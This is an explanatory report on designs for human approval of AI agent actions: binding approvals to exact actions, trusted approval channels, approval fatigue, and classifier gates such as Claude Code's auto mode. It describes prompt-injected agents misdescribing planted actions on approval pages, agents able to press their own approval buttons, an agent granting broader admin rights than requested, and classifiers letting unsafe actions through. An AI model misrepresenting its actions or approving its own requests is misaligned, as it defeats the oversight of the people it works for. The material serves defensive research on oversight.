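Rendered images help when a device can't display the letters of a language. This was a limitation of small security keys, but ordinary phones and computers can display most scripts, so the advantage is now slight. Captured images are worse than text for language, because they show the payroll program in whatever language the agent was using. If the program is in Japanese and the manager reads only English, software can label the five fields of the record in English from a fixed list, but it would have to recognise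 and then translate the words in a screenshot, and either step can go wrong. The familiar layout may still help a manager who reads the language slowly but knows the form well.

Blind approvers need a text version of any image, and UAF lets the server send one transaction as both text and image. The WebAuthn image extension had fields for the content and its type, but none for a description. For a rendered image, the record the software drew it from is enough. For a captured image, somebody would have to decide which details of the window were relevant, and a blind manager would lose what the screenshot was meant to add. If the payroll program makes its form fields available, the approval page should list them as text. Otherwise, a sighted colleague may need to check the screen as well.

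People with partial sight may also prefer text, which they can enlarge without scrolling sideways across a picture. But some people who find reading difficult would do better with a picture of a familiar screen than with a line of technical terms. An approval page can offer both text and an image.

### When to rely on a picture

Supporters can reasonably rely on a captured image if its source is known, it is fresh, and a text record appears beside it.

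A known source means software outside the agent takes the screenshot directly from the display. In the systems that Liu and colleagues describe, the program running the agent both supplies the screenshots and delivers the clicks, so it shouldn't also provide the evidence for approving them. That separate software should hold the click, capture the window and mark exactly where the click will land. Without the mark, the manager sees two rows and two Grant buttons and has to trust the agent about which one it will click.

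The software has to capture the window twice to check that the image the manager approved is still current. It sends the first capture to the manager and takes the second after approval, just before releasing the click. If the target or any field on the form has changed, the manager has to look again. The designer must decide which parts of the window to compare, because otherwise a change to the clock in the corner would invalidate the approval.

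The manager checks the picture against the text record, which the software also logs. Any mismatch between the two should stop the action. The manager should refuse if the record specifies four hours but the expiry field is blank. The manager should also refuse if the subsidiary box is ticked, even if they wouldn't mind granting those rights too, because the log would then understate what the payroll system did.

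## The case for binding approval to the exact action

The j.ortiz request could appear on either of two approval pages. On the first, the payroll manager reads a sentence that the agent wrote, and the Approve button lets the agent carry on. On the second, the manager sees a picture that separate software drew from the action record, and the button releases only that record. The second page is much safer. Supporters of binding therefore care less about whether the display is text or an image than about what produces it and which action the approval can release.

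The arguments for typed authorisation and image-based approval already depend on binding approval to the exact action, since both methods need software outside the agent to hold the action until the manager answers.

### What you see is what you sign

Electronic contract signing has long had a similar problem. The computer signs a file, but the person sees only what a program displays, so a malicious program could display one contract and sign another. Security engineers call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, can meet this requirement by having a protected chip send the transaction details straight to the device's own screen, where a virus on the computer can't alter them.

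*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies the rule to coding agents. Many of these agents write the description that the person approves, and researchers have shown that such descriptions can misstate what the agent is about to do. Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity and defines it by four conditions.

1. Truthful rendering. A trusted mediator, meaning software outside the agent, works out the description from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
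2. Faithfulness. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it gains extra privileges or destroys something for good.
3. Trusted path. The person reads the description and answers it through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. Binding. No other action can run under that approval.

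Each condition prevents a different failure. If only binding is missing, the payroll manager reads an accurate page about j.ortiz, and the agent then changes the account. If only the trusted path is missing, the page is accurate and the approval matches the action, but the agent may have pressed the approval button itself.

Weng argues that this is harder for agents than for banks, for two reasons. First, the component that normally writes the description is the one under attack, so no part of the agent can serve as the trusted screen. Second, a bank transfer is readable once software has formatted it, while an agent's action may reach the mediator as a low-level command whose effect takes work to determine. No software can determine the effect of every command. For example, if the agent runs a compiled program of unknown origin, the command may show little more than the program's name.

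### The mediator and its analyser

Weng therefore settles for a weaker version of the faithfulness condition. The mediator must show every relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify something, the mediator must label it uninspectable or high-risk. Weng calls this Consent Integrity relative to an analyser. It aims to prevent any "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action runs although the mediator neither showed the danger nor flagged the action.

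In Weng's design, the mediator intercepts each command before it runs, converts it to a plain form and checks it for dangerous effects. If the command starts a script, the mediator checks the script as well. It also records where files came from. A script that the agent wrote while the mediator was monitoring it has already been checked and can run without a new prompt, but a script from the internet triggers a warning. The person sees only the commands that have a dangerous effect or that the mediator can't analyse. The agent's own description, labelled as untrusted, may appear beside the mediator's.

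Weng built the analysis and the binding in about 500 lines of code and tested them on two public collections of commands compiled by others. The first was GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, which yielded 1,330 commands across 478 programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and passed the other 133 without warning. It named a specific danger in 405 of the flagged commands. It marked the other 792, about two thirds, only as uninspectable, so the approver would have received a warning but little help in deciding.

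All 133 silent passes went through programs on the prototype's trust list, the set of tools whose commands can run without a prompt if they look harmless. Weng found that 85 of the 133 wrote to temporary folders, which the analyser didn't count as outside the project.

The second collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 example commands showing normal use of 6,503 tools. The prototype marked 87.0% of them (about 25,000) uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the trust list. It would have asked a person to approve 95.9% of the commands and let the other 4.1% run without a prompt. Weng considers 87.0% a better measure of needless prompts than 95.9%, since some of the commands delete files or use special privileges and so warrant a prompt.

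Both results depend on the trust list. A shorter list lets through fewer abuses of trusted tools but prompts the person more often. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines commands only as they leave the agent can trade missed abuses against prompts but can't keep both low. Better analysis helps somewhat. Extending the prototype to detect more writes to sensitive locations and more credential reads cut its silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%.

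The 87.0% probably overstates how often a working developer would see a prompt. The collection gives every tool equal weight, however few people use it, and a developer who relies on the same thirty tools every day could put most of them on the list. But the silent passes came through those same tools.

Weng also wrote 22 malicious test cases. The prototype explained 17 and flagged the other five, and it raised no needless prompts on ten harmless workflows. These results deserve little weight, as Weng says, because the same person wrote the tests and the analyser. An earlier version also scored perfectly on its own tests but missed common abuses.

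More importantly, Weng's prototype lacks two parts that the design assumes: a way to force a real agent to send every action through the mediator, and a trusted path to the person. Weng tested the prototype against a simple stand-in for a compromised agent, not a commercial product. The 10.0% is therefore the failure rate of the analysis when everything around it works. In a real installation, an agent that bypassed the mediator would also avoid the analysis.

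The payroll request is much easier to analyse than a Unix command. If the payroll system has a programming interface that accepts an action, a role, an account and a duration as separate values, the mediator has almost nothing to decode. The case for binding is strongest for actions like this, and a company can put some of its actions into this form. It can take the Grant button away from a screen agent, let the agent submit an action record, and have ordinary software call the payroll system after approval. The agent then no longer clicks at a pair of coordinates, which removes most of the reason for showing the manager a screenshot.

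### Turning the record into a hash

Software can bind an approval to a record, such as a contract awaiting signature, by using the record's hash to identify it. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any data into a 64-character code. The same data always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code.

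Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that works this way. For j.ortiz, the gateway would work as follows.

1. The agent sends its proposal to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine.
2. The gateway writes the proposal in a standard form, stores it and computes its hash. Say the hash begins 7c1e.
3. The gateway draws an approval page from the stored record and serves it to the payroll manager's phone. The agent receives only a reference number.
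4. The manager reads the page and approves with a passkey, a signing key that the phone unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone signs a code that the gateway derived from the hash, the reference number and a random number.
5. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway checks that the approval is valid and unused, marks it as used and executes the stored record.

Leaving out two minor fields, the gateway computes:

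```
record hash  = SHA-256(record)
signed value = SHA-256(record hash, reference number, random number)
```

Suppose that after the manager approves, the agent sends a slightly different request, for j.ortiz2. The gateway hashes the new request and gets a code beginning b093. This doesn't match 7c1e, so the gateway refuses the request. The agent can't put the new hash in the approval, because the manager's signature covers the old one, and it can't sign a new approval, because the key is on the manager's phone.

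The table below uses the same invented hashes and a ten-minute limit on the approval.

| What the agent submits after approval | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admin on payroll for j.ortiz, four hours | 7c1e… | The grant runs |
| Admin on payroll for j.ortiz2, four hours | b093… | Refused: different action |
| The approved request for a second time | 7c1e… | Refused: already used |
| The approved request, an hour late | 7c1e… | Refused: expired |

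In the last two rows the hash is correct, so a hash alone isn't enough. If approvals weren't single-use, an agent could use one to restore j.ortiz's rights every four hours. If they didn't expire, it could save one until next month, when the manager has forgotten about it. The agent has ten minutes to use the approval, but this limit doesn't affect how long the rights last.

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, gives the example of an employee who approves a machinery purchase. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new delivery address. An expiry limit wouldn't catch the change, because two minutes is well within any sensible limit, but the hash would no longer match. Tsipursky wants the system to stop and ask for a fresh decision. He also objects to letting an approval for one payment cover a later one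 just because both happen in the same login session.

Single-use approval causes a problem when a connection fails. If the payroll system grants the rights but its reply never arrives, the agent will reasonably try again. Vuppala, a product manager writing in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, handles a similar case by having an identical retry return the original tracking number without creating a second request. He also wants software to check, just before granting access, that the person is still eligible and the approver still has authority. If j.ortiz moved to another department five minutes ago, the grant no longer makes sense, even though the record and its hash are unchanged.

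The standard form in step 2 can cause trouble because two programs that write the same number differently will compute different hashes for the same action. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimal numbers in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also binds approvals to exact actions, would hash differently in software written in another programming language. A mismatch makes the system refuse a legitimate action, which is safer than running a wrong one, but too many refusals would tempt somebody to switch the check off.

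### How well binding works, and how rare it is

Kodathala and colleagues tested four ways an action could change or repeat after a person had approved it. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and none succeeded against ASU. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because binding approval to the exact action makes such changes and repeats impossible rather than less likely.

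They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to confirm that ASU runs only what the manager approved. The proof assumes that the manager decides from the trusted part of the page rather than from the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and that the page shows the action whose hash the phone signs. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way to defeat the protection. A company that installs such a gateway therefore still has to secure the page and the registration process, and make sure the manager pays attention to the trusted part of the page.

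Few of the toolkits that developers use to build agents provide binding by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which will not resume a run if the action's details have changed since approval. One passed partly, and in the other four the action could change after approval. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state let one approval count twice. Kodathala and colleagues judged that none of the toolkits produces a signed record of approval that an outsider could verify.

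By default, half of the mechanisms measured don't tie the approval to the action. A careful developer can add that link, but a developer who adds a pause for approval may well assume that the toolkit already provides it.

### Who draws the page

Binding does not help if the manager approves the wrong record. Kodathala and colleagues therefore compared pages the agent wrote with pages the gateway generated from the record. They used 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of agents' resistance to prompt injection. Each pair combined a user's task with a planted one, and the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the planted one.

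A simulated approver compared each page with the user's task. The planted action succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the page and 3% of the time when the gateway drew it. That 3% came from actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval. The simulated approver never made a comparison mistake, so the result is a best case.

Another simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever they appeared. The gateway's page did not help this approver, because the page included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and the planted action again succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the box cut the figure to 5%. This suggests leaving the agent's explanation off the page for a payroll grant, where five fields already contain everything the manager needs.

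The researchers also asked 15 AI models, from nine vendors, to act as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's page. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the gateway's page, but none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of those refusals seem to have been caused by the test setup. The page showed placeholder text instead of a real report, and the models gave that as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to the models.

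In all of these tests, the approver received text, and changing only who wrote it changed the results greatly. This is good evidence that the source of a display matters, but the tests didn't include a picture, so they don't show whether format matters too. They also didn't include any people, so they don't show whether a payroll manager would read the page.

The page also has to make different records look different. Kodathala and colleagues found that the sample approval card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol did not ensure this. The approval was correctly tied to the merchant's identifier, but the card displayed a name the merchant had chosen, so two merchants could look the same. On the payroll page, "Jordan Ortiz" might refer to either j.ortiz or j.ortiz2, so the page should show the account identifier as well as the name.

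### A channel the agent can't reach

A screen agent that can see a Confirm button can usually press it. A partial remedy is to keep approval prompts out of the agent's screenshots, so that the operator sees them on the monitor but the agent does not. Some operating systems, including Windows and Android, let a program exclude its own windows from screenshots. Hiding the prompt is particularly useful if it contains a one-time code that the agent could otherwise read and enter.

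Hiding the prompt from the agent doesn't stop the agent from answering it, because a keystroke or misplaced click can still reach a window the agent can't see. The software behind the prompt must therefore also reject input that comes from programs rather than the physical keyboard or mouse. Windows does something similar by default when a program asks for administrator rights, switching to a separate "secure desktop" where ordinary programs can't draw or send input.

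Moving the prompt to a phone is simpler, provided the agent can't access the phone, but it's less clear that this is safer than a properly protected window on the same computer. Kodathala and colleagues compared the two and got identical results in 137 of 140 test conditions, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But their tests never let the attacker take over the computer's display, which is when a phone would help. Weng considers the trusted path weakest in a text terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate channel.

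The manager's phone is no longer a separate device if the company installs software that mirrors it on the agent's desktop. A passkey stored on the agent's computer has the same problem. Passkey registration also needs protection, because an agent that registered the first passkey in the manager's name could approve its own requests. ASU accepts a first passkey only with a one-time link sent to the person through another channel.

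### The payment precedent

For years, European payment law has required a version of binding that lawyers call dynamic linking, as part of its rules on strong customer authentication. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and the code the provider accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee. As Gervais notes, changing either one invalidates the code.

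According to the recitals printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), providers may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods that meet the security requirements. The rule sets requirements for what the payer knows and what the code covers, but the quoted duties don't specify typing or clicking, text or image. It is therefore a good precedent for the view that format is secondary.

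The payment approach is too narrow to copy directly, because an amount and a payee describe most of what matters about a payment, but agents' actions often have other important details. Kodathala and colleagues tested a page that showed only those two fields. With an agent that described its actions honestly, 20% of planted actions got past a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, compared with 6% when the page showed the whole action. A payroll page limited to two fields might show the manager "admin" and "j.ortiz" but not that the rights last for a year.

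W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is a newer version of the same idea for web payments. WebAuthn can sign a payment, but it doesn't specify how to show the payment to the person. *Secure Payment Confirmation* makes the browser display the payment details and include them in what the person's device signs. The bank can then compare the signed details with the payment it expects and detect a merchant who gave the bank one amount and the browser another.

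W3C's reasons for the new specification also count against designs like ASU. Without the specification, a bank would have to put the payment details in WebAuthn's challenge, a field meant to stop anyone from reusing an old signature. W3C calls this a misuse, partly because each bank would have to invent its own format and nothing guarantees that the person sees what the field contains. ASU puts its hash in the same field. It still prevents reuse because it includes a random number, but the manager depends on the gateway's page to show the right action. No general equivalent of the specification exists yet for admin rights, so designers have little choice but to use the challenge field.

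Progress has been slow even for payments. Secure Payment Confirmation first became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of drafting, on 15 June 2023 (W3C, 2023). The version of 2 July 2026 was still at that stage and needed two independent implementations before it could advance. The specification protects only against malicious websites and scripts, so the final fingerprint or PIN check has to guard against an agent that controls the whole computer from outside the browser.

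### What a touch, a face or a signature proves

WebAuthn Level 3 became a finished standard on 25 August 2026, when W3C published it as a Recommendation. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports no substantive changes from the candidate version of 26 May. A company can build on it with confidence, provided it accounts for the hardware's limits.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
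|---|---|---|
| A touch on a security key | Somebody was at the device | Who it was and what they wanted |
| The phone accepts a PIN, fingerprint or face | Somebody could unlock the manager's key | Which of the three they used, and what they saw |
| A liveness check | A living person was in front of the camera | Whether it was the right person, and whether they agreed |
| A valid signature on the record's hash | The manager's key signed that exact record | Whether the screen showed that record |

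Gervais cites a requirement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A phone's camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else, so NIST requires a deliberate step, such as tapping a button, before a face counts as an intention to sign in. Even with that step, the face is evidence only that the owner meant to sign in, not that they meant to give j.ortiz admin rights.

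Hardware makes it much harder for malware to forge an employee's approval. Tempo's *Human authorization in agentic workflows* describes a system that requires a fingerprint tap on the employee's laptop before certain operations. Tempo wanted a step that malware couldn't complete with the employee's stored credentials. It also required each approval to apply to a specific change or deployment, rather than serve as a general "yes".

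The Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) is an attempt to standardise this combination. iProov, a company that sells face verification, published it in September 2026 as an experimental specification, with test data and a partial implementation. HAPS links a machine-readable action to evidence that a person was present, but lets each organisation choose the evidence. It is one company's proposal, open to criticism and other implementations, and doesn't have the standing of WebAuthn.

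iProov later launched a service based on it. The named approver sees the action and passes a face check, and the service then issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. If the amount or the destination of a payment changes, the credential no longer matches and the system blocks the payment. This is the company's own description, and an independent test would be worth more. iProov's chief executive argues that agents can't impersonate people because they "will never have faces". But the service receives data from a camera, not a face, so its protection depends on detecting a recording or an artificial image. That may be achievable, but it's an engineering claim that somebody has to test.

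The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows why the last row of the table matters. Several people at Bybit had to sign a transfer out of a reserve wallet. Attackers had tampered with the web page the signers used, so it showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers' hardware devices displayed the real transaction only as technical data that was hard to interpret. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea.

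In Weng's terms, binding worked at Bybit but truthful rendering failed. The system executed exactly what the signers had signed, but the page misrepresented it. Extra approvers added little protection because they all used the same page. For payroll, a second manager helps most if they read the request through a different system or check it by phone with j.ortiz's department.

### Actions that add up

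A bound approval covers only one action, so it may not prevent harm that comes from a sequence of actions. Suppose a payroll manager approves admin rights for j.ortiz to repair a fault, and the repair puts everyone's salary into a diagnostic file. The manager then approves sending that file to an outside contractor, who receives the salaries even though both approval pages were accurate and both hashes matched.

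*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* addresses this case with a proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where data came from and shows the approver what the pending action would complete, given the actions before it. The eleven o'clock page would then warn that the file contains salaries that j.ortiz's new rights had exposed. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster with the ledger than with an ordinary log containing the same evidence, though the sample was too small to confirm the difference in approval rates.

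The ledger needs reliable tracking of data across every system involved, which is much more than a hash of five fields. It also can't warn the manager about an action that never reaches the approval page, such as sending diagnostic files when company policy lets the agent do so without asking.

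## The case for asking people less often

Supporters of the fourth position want agents to do more things without asking. They are content for the payroll manager to approve admin rights for j.ortiz, but they object to the manager also approving forty trivial requests on the same day, because by the time the payroll request arrives, the manager is approving out of habit. They think narrow permissions, fixed rules and automated checks should handle most actions, and people should see only those where their judgement could change the outcome.

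### Amazon's argument

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made this case to the technology news site The Register. He thinks people overrate their own reliability and are "not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree.

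According to Playtech.ro's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, Brandwine compares repeated approval to the "normalisation of deviance", in which people follow a rule strictly at first, get used to false alarms, and then react slowly to a real one. An employee who has to press "approve" hundreds of times a day may press it just to keep the work moving.

He would ask for human approval only when it is absolutely necessary. For everything else, Amazon proposes "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity and limited rights, and the log shows which employee it was acting for. If the IT-support agent changed an account, the entry would name both the agent and the help-desk worker who started it. The limited rights are meant to prevent mistakes, and the log helps the company find out afterwards what went wrong.

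After a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted code changes, Amazon also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated wiki. The reviews are consistent with Brandwine's position if they cover a few important changes, but harder to reconcile with it if they cover every AI-assisted change.

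Figures from Claude Code support his account of how users respond to frequent prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Prompting for every action can therefore lead some users to turn the prompts off entirely.

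The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people take a question about a whole task more seriously than one about a single command. A plan also contains more to disagree with, which may explain part of the difference.

### How much to hand over

The developer chooses how much an agent involves people, and even a very capable agent can ask before every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named after the user's role. The examples below apply these levels to the IT-support agent.

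| Level | User's role | What happens with a help-desk ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The worker handles the ticket and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the worker can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the worker for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and stops when it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action |
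| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the worker can only watch or switch it off |

"Operator" here has the narrower meaning of a user who directs all the work. Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment.

A confirmation step is typical of level 4, which Feng and colleagues consider ideal for work with many low-stakes decisions. They leave two problems open. Users who have stopped paying attention may approve anything, and the agent may not know which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

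Supporters of fewer requests sometimes read too much into the paper by Feng and colleagues. In discussing safety tests of whether an agent can earn money on its own, Feng and colleagues point out that an agent which could do so after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They didn't measure how much protection approvals give. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) nevertheless cites their paper as showing that level 4 and level 5 agents carry similar risks, and concludes that approving each action is equivalent to no approval.

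### Limits that don't depend on attention

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The IT-support agent's account on the payroll system might be able to read the list of roles and submit a request, but not grant anything. If a planted instruction causes the agent to try, the payroll system blocks the attempt whether or not anyone notices it.

Choosing the limits is difficult. An IT-support agent that can't change any account is very safe but not very useful. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on agents that browse the web, recommends least privilege but warns that tight permissions can block legitimate work while loose ones fail to stop serious attacks.

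An allow-list names the actions that may run without a prompt. Any other action gets a prompt or a refusal, so forgetting a dangerous action when designing the list causes an inconvenience. With a list of forbidden actions, the same oversight would let the action run. Weng's trade-off between needless prompts and missed abuses also applies here.

People can also add to such a list as they work by approving a type of action once for all future cases. AWS accepts this for routine operations but wants each standing permission to be easy to revoke and tied to a specific command, resource or pattern of values. The riskiest operations should not be eligible, or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals. Permission to reset passwords for the sales team until the end of March would qualify, but permission to reset any password would not, because it would remove human oversight from every reset,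 including the payroll manager's.

The files an agent works on shouldn't be able to loosen its permission rules. In Claude Code, a settings file inside a project can't switch on auto mode or bypass the permission checks, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This restriction is sensible because a user may have downloaded the project from a stranger.

A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent can work without affecting anything outside. The IT-support agent could rehearse a repair on a copy of the payroll system filled with invented employees. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The real grant still has to happen in the real payroll system, so a sandbox can reduce mistakes before the approval but can't replace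 the approval.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

Some actions remain that the agent is able to take and that could do damage. The usual advice is to sort them by how much harm they could cause and whether anybody can undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates reversibility from approval. Whether a company can undo an action depends on its tools and on the practical cost of going back, whoever authorised it. Whether a person must approve it is a design choice. A company could sort the IT-support agent's work like this:

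| Action | Possible harm | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an employee's department | Slight | There is nothing to undo | Runs, with a log entry |
| Restore a file from backup | Overwrites a newer version | Yes, if it kept that version | Runs under a standing permission |
| Email somebody outside the company | Discloses confidential material | No | One person approves |
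| Grant admin rights on payroll | Exposes salaries or redirects pay | It can withdraw the rights, but not always repair the damage | The payroll manager approves the exact action |
| Delete the payroll database | Stops everyone's pay | Perhaps, slowly, from backups | The agent has no permission to do it |

The most harmful action in the table, deleting the payroll database, is blocked without asking anyone to confirm it. An IT-support agent never needs to do this, so a confirmation request would only create a chance for someone to approve it by mistake.

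How an action is handled can also depend on the circumstances. AWS suggests combining the type of action with signals such as its frequency, the time of day and any recent anomalies. One password reset at eleven in the morning may be routine, while the thirtieth in ten minutes should go to a person. AWS also advises periodically reviewing the approval records for signs of fatigue and adjusting the thresholds.

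Sorting is least reliable when the danger depends on context. Shapira and colleagues judge that a confirmation step can block plainly dangerous actions, such as switching on a camera, but gives only partial protection when a harmful step resembles part of the task. In their example, planted text sends an agent to a different website because the current one is supposedly out of date. The agent may see this as helpful and never ask for confirmation. The IT-support agent has the same problem with attachments. A rule based only on the type of action treats leaking the salary file by adding it to a ticket the same as adding a routine file.

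### When the agent decides whether to ask

Some designs let the agent decide when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI trained Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, to ask before consequential steps. Its system card reported that it did so in roughly nine out of ten test cases that called for it. Operator was an early product, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

Tests by Shapira and colleagues in the same year show why a good average can mislead. Operator was less likely to ask for confirmation when planted text read like a recommendation than when it read like an order. Agents were also more likely to take sensitive actions without asking when the user had told them to carry on unattended, which is riskier because nobody is watching. For a confirmation step to be dependable, something other than the agent should therefore decide when it applies, such as a fixed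 rule, as AWS recommends, or a second model that reviews the agent's actions.

### A classifier in place of the approver

Auto mode in Claude Code is the best-documented example of the second approach. It sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic describes.

1. Tools that can only read or search run freely, along with specific actions that the user has allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run freely, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the files, lets the user review them later.
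3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning through the decision. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the share of overstepping actions that got through rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages, the figure Anthropic reports for the full system.

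The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it. Shapira and colleagues propose a separate judge built on the same principle. However, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the IT-support agent had read the j.ortiz ticket through a tool, a classifier like this would receive the request to change j.ortiz2 but not the ticket, so it couldn't check which account the ticket named.

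When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system falls back on human approval. A person therefore mostly reviews actions that the classifier has already blocked. Anthropic has since added categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

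In an incident at Anthropic that closely resembles the payroll case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. According to Anthropic, auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the change. A tired approver might have seen the word "billing" and approved it.

Anthropic published several comparisons when it made auto mode the default. In a study it commissioned, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6%. Another comparison covered real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker than it looks because users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different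 work, and because a model graded the harm.

In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves provided nearly all the resistance, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. A more informative test used attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

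Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also conceded in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. By that advice, a classifier shouldn't make the final decision on payroll admin rights.

### An independent test

A team from Hong Kong and Zurich tested auto mode on requests that left some doubt about what the user had authorised. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests covering four jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in three ways:

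- The wording ranged from an explicit command to a hint that something "could use attention".
- The target ranged from a single named item to a broad group, only part of which the user was entitled to change.
- The setting was either low-risk, such as a development queue, or high-risk, such as a production queue.

A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and setting determined which items each request covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated test environments with auto mode on, and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model judged each action against the rule. A person checked 50 of those judgements and agreed with 44.

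| Actions | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it didn't examine | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The last row follows from the design, because auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project to the classifier. In the test, some project files stood for live data, and the agent sometimes edited them directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Real companies rarely keep a list in a project folder that deletes their stored files when edited, so 81.0% probably overstates the risk in an ordinary installation. The 70.3% is a fairer measure of the classifier. The gap still matters for companies that keep live settings in project folders, because version control can restore a file but can't undo what another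 system did after reading it.

As Ji and colleagues stress, Anthropic's 17% came from ordinary work, so neither figure contradicts it. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets with similar names side by side, such as job-dev-4812-a and job-dev-4819-x. The payroll system has the same problem with j.ortiz and j.ortiz2, so the harder test is more relevant to that request. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and repeating the test might give better results.

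Vague wording had no clear effect on how often the classifier missed unsafe actions. It missed 80.8% after explicit commands and 87.8% after the vaguest hints, but its lowest rate, 72.7%, came at the second of the four levels. It missed more when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered the broadest group (77.6%), possibly because a command affecting one wrong job looks more routine than one affecting many. The evidence for this difference is thin. The paper states that the confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap, but the intervals it prints do, and the difference shrinks or disappears within individual jobs.

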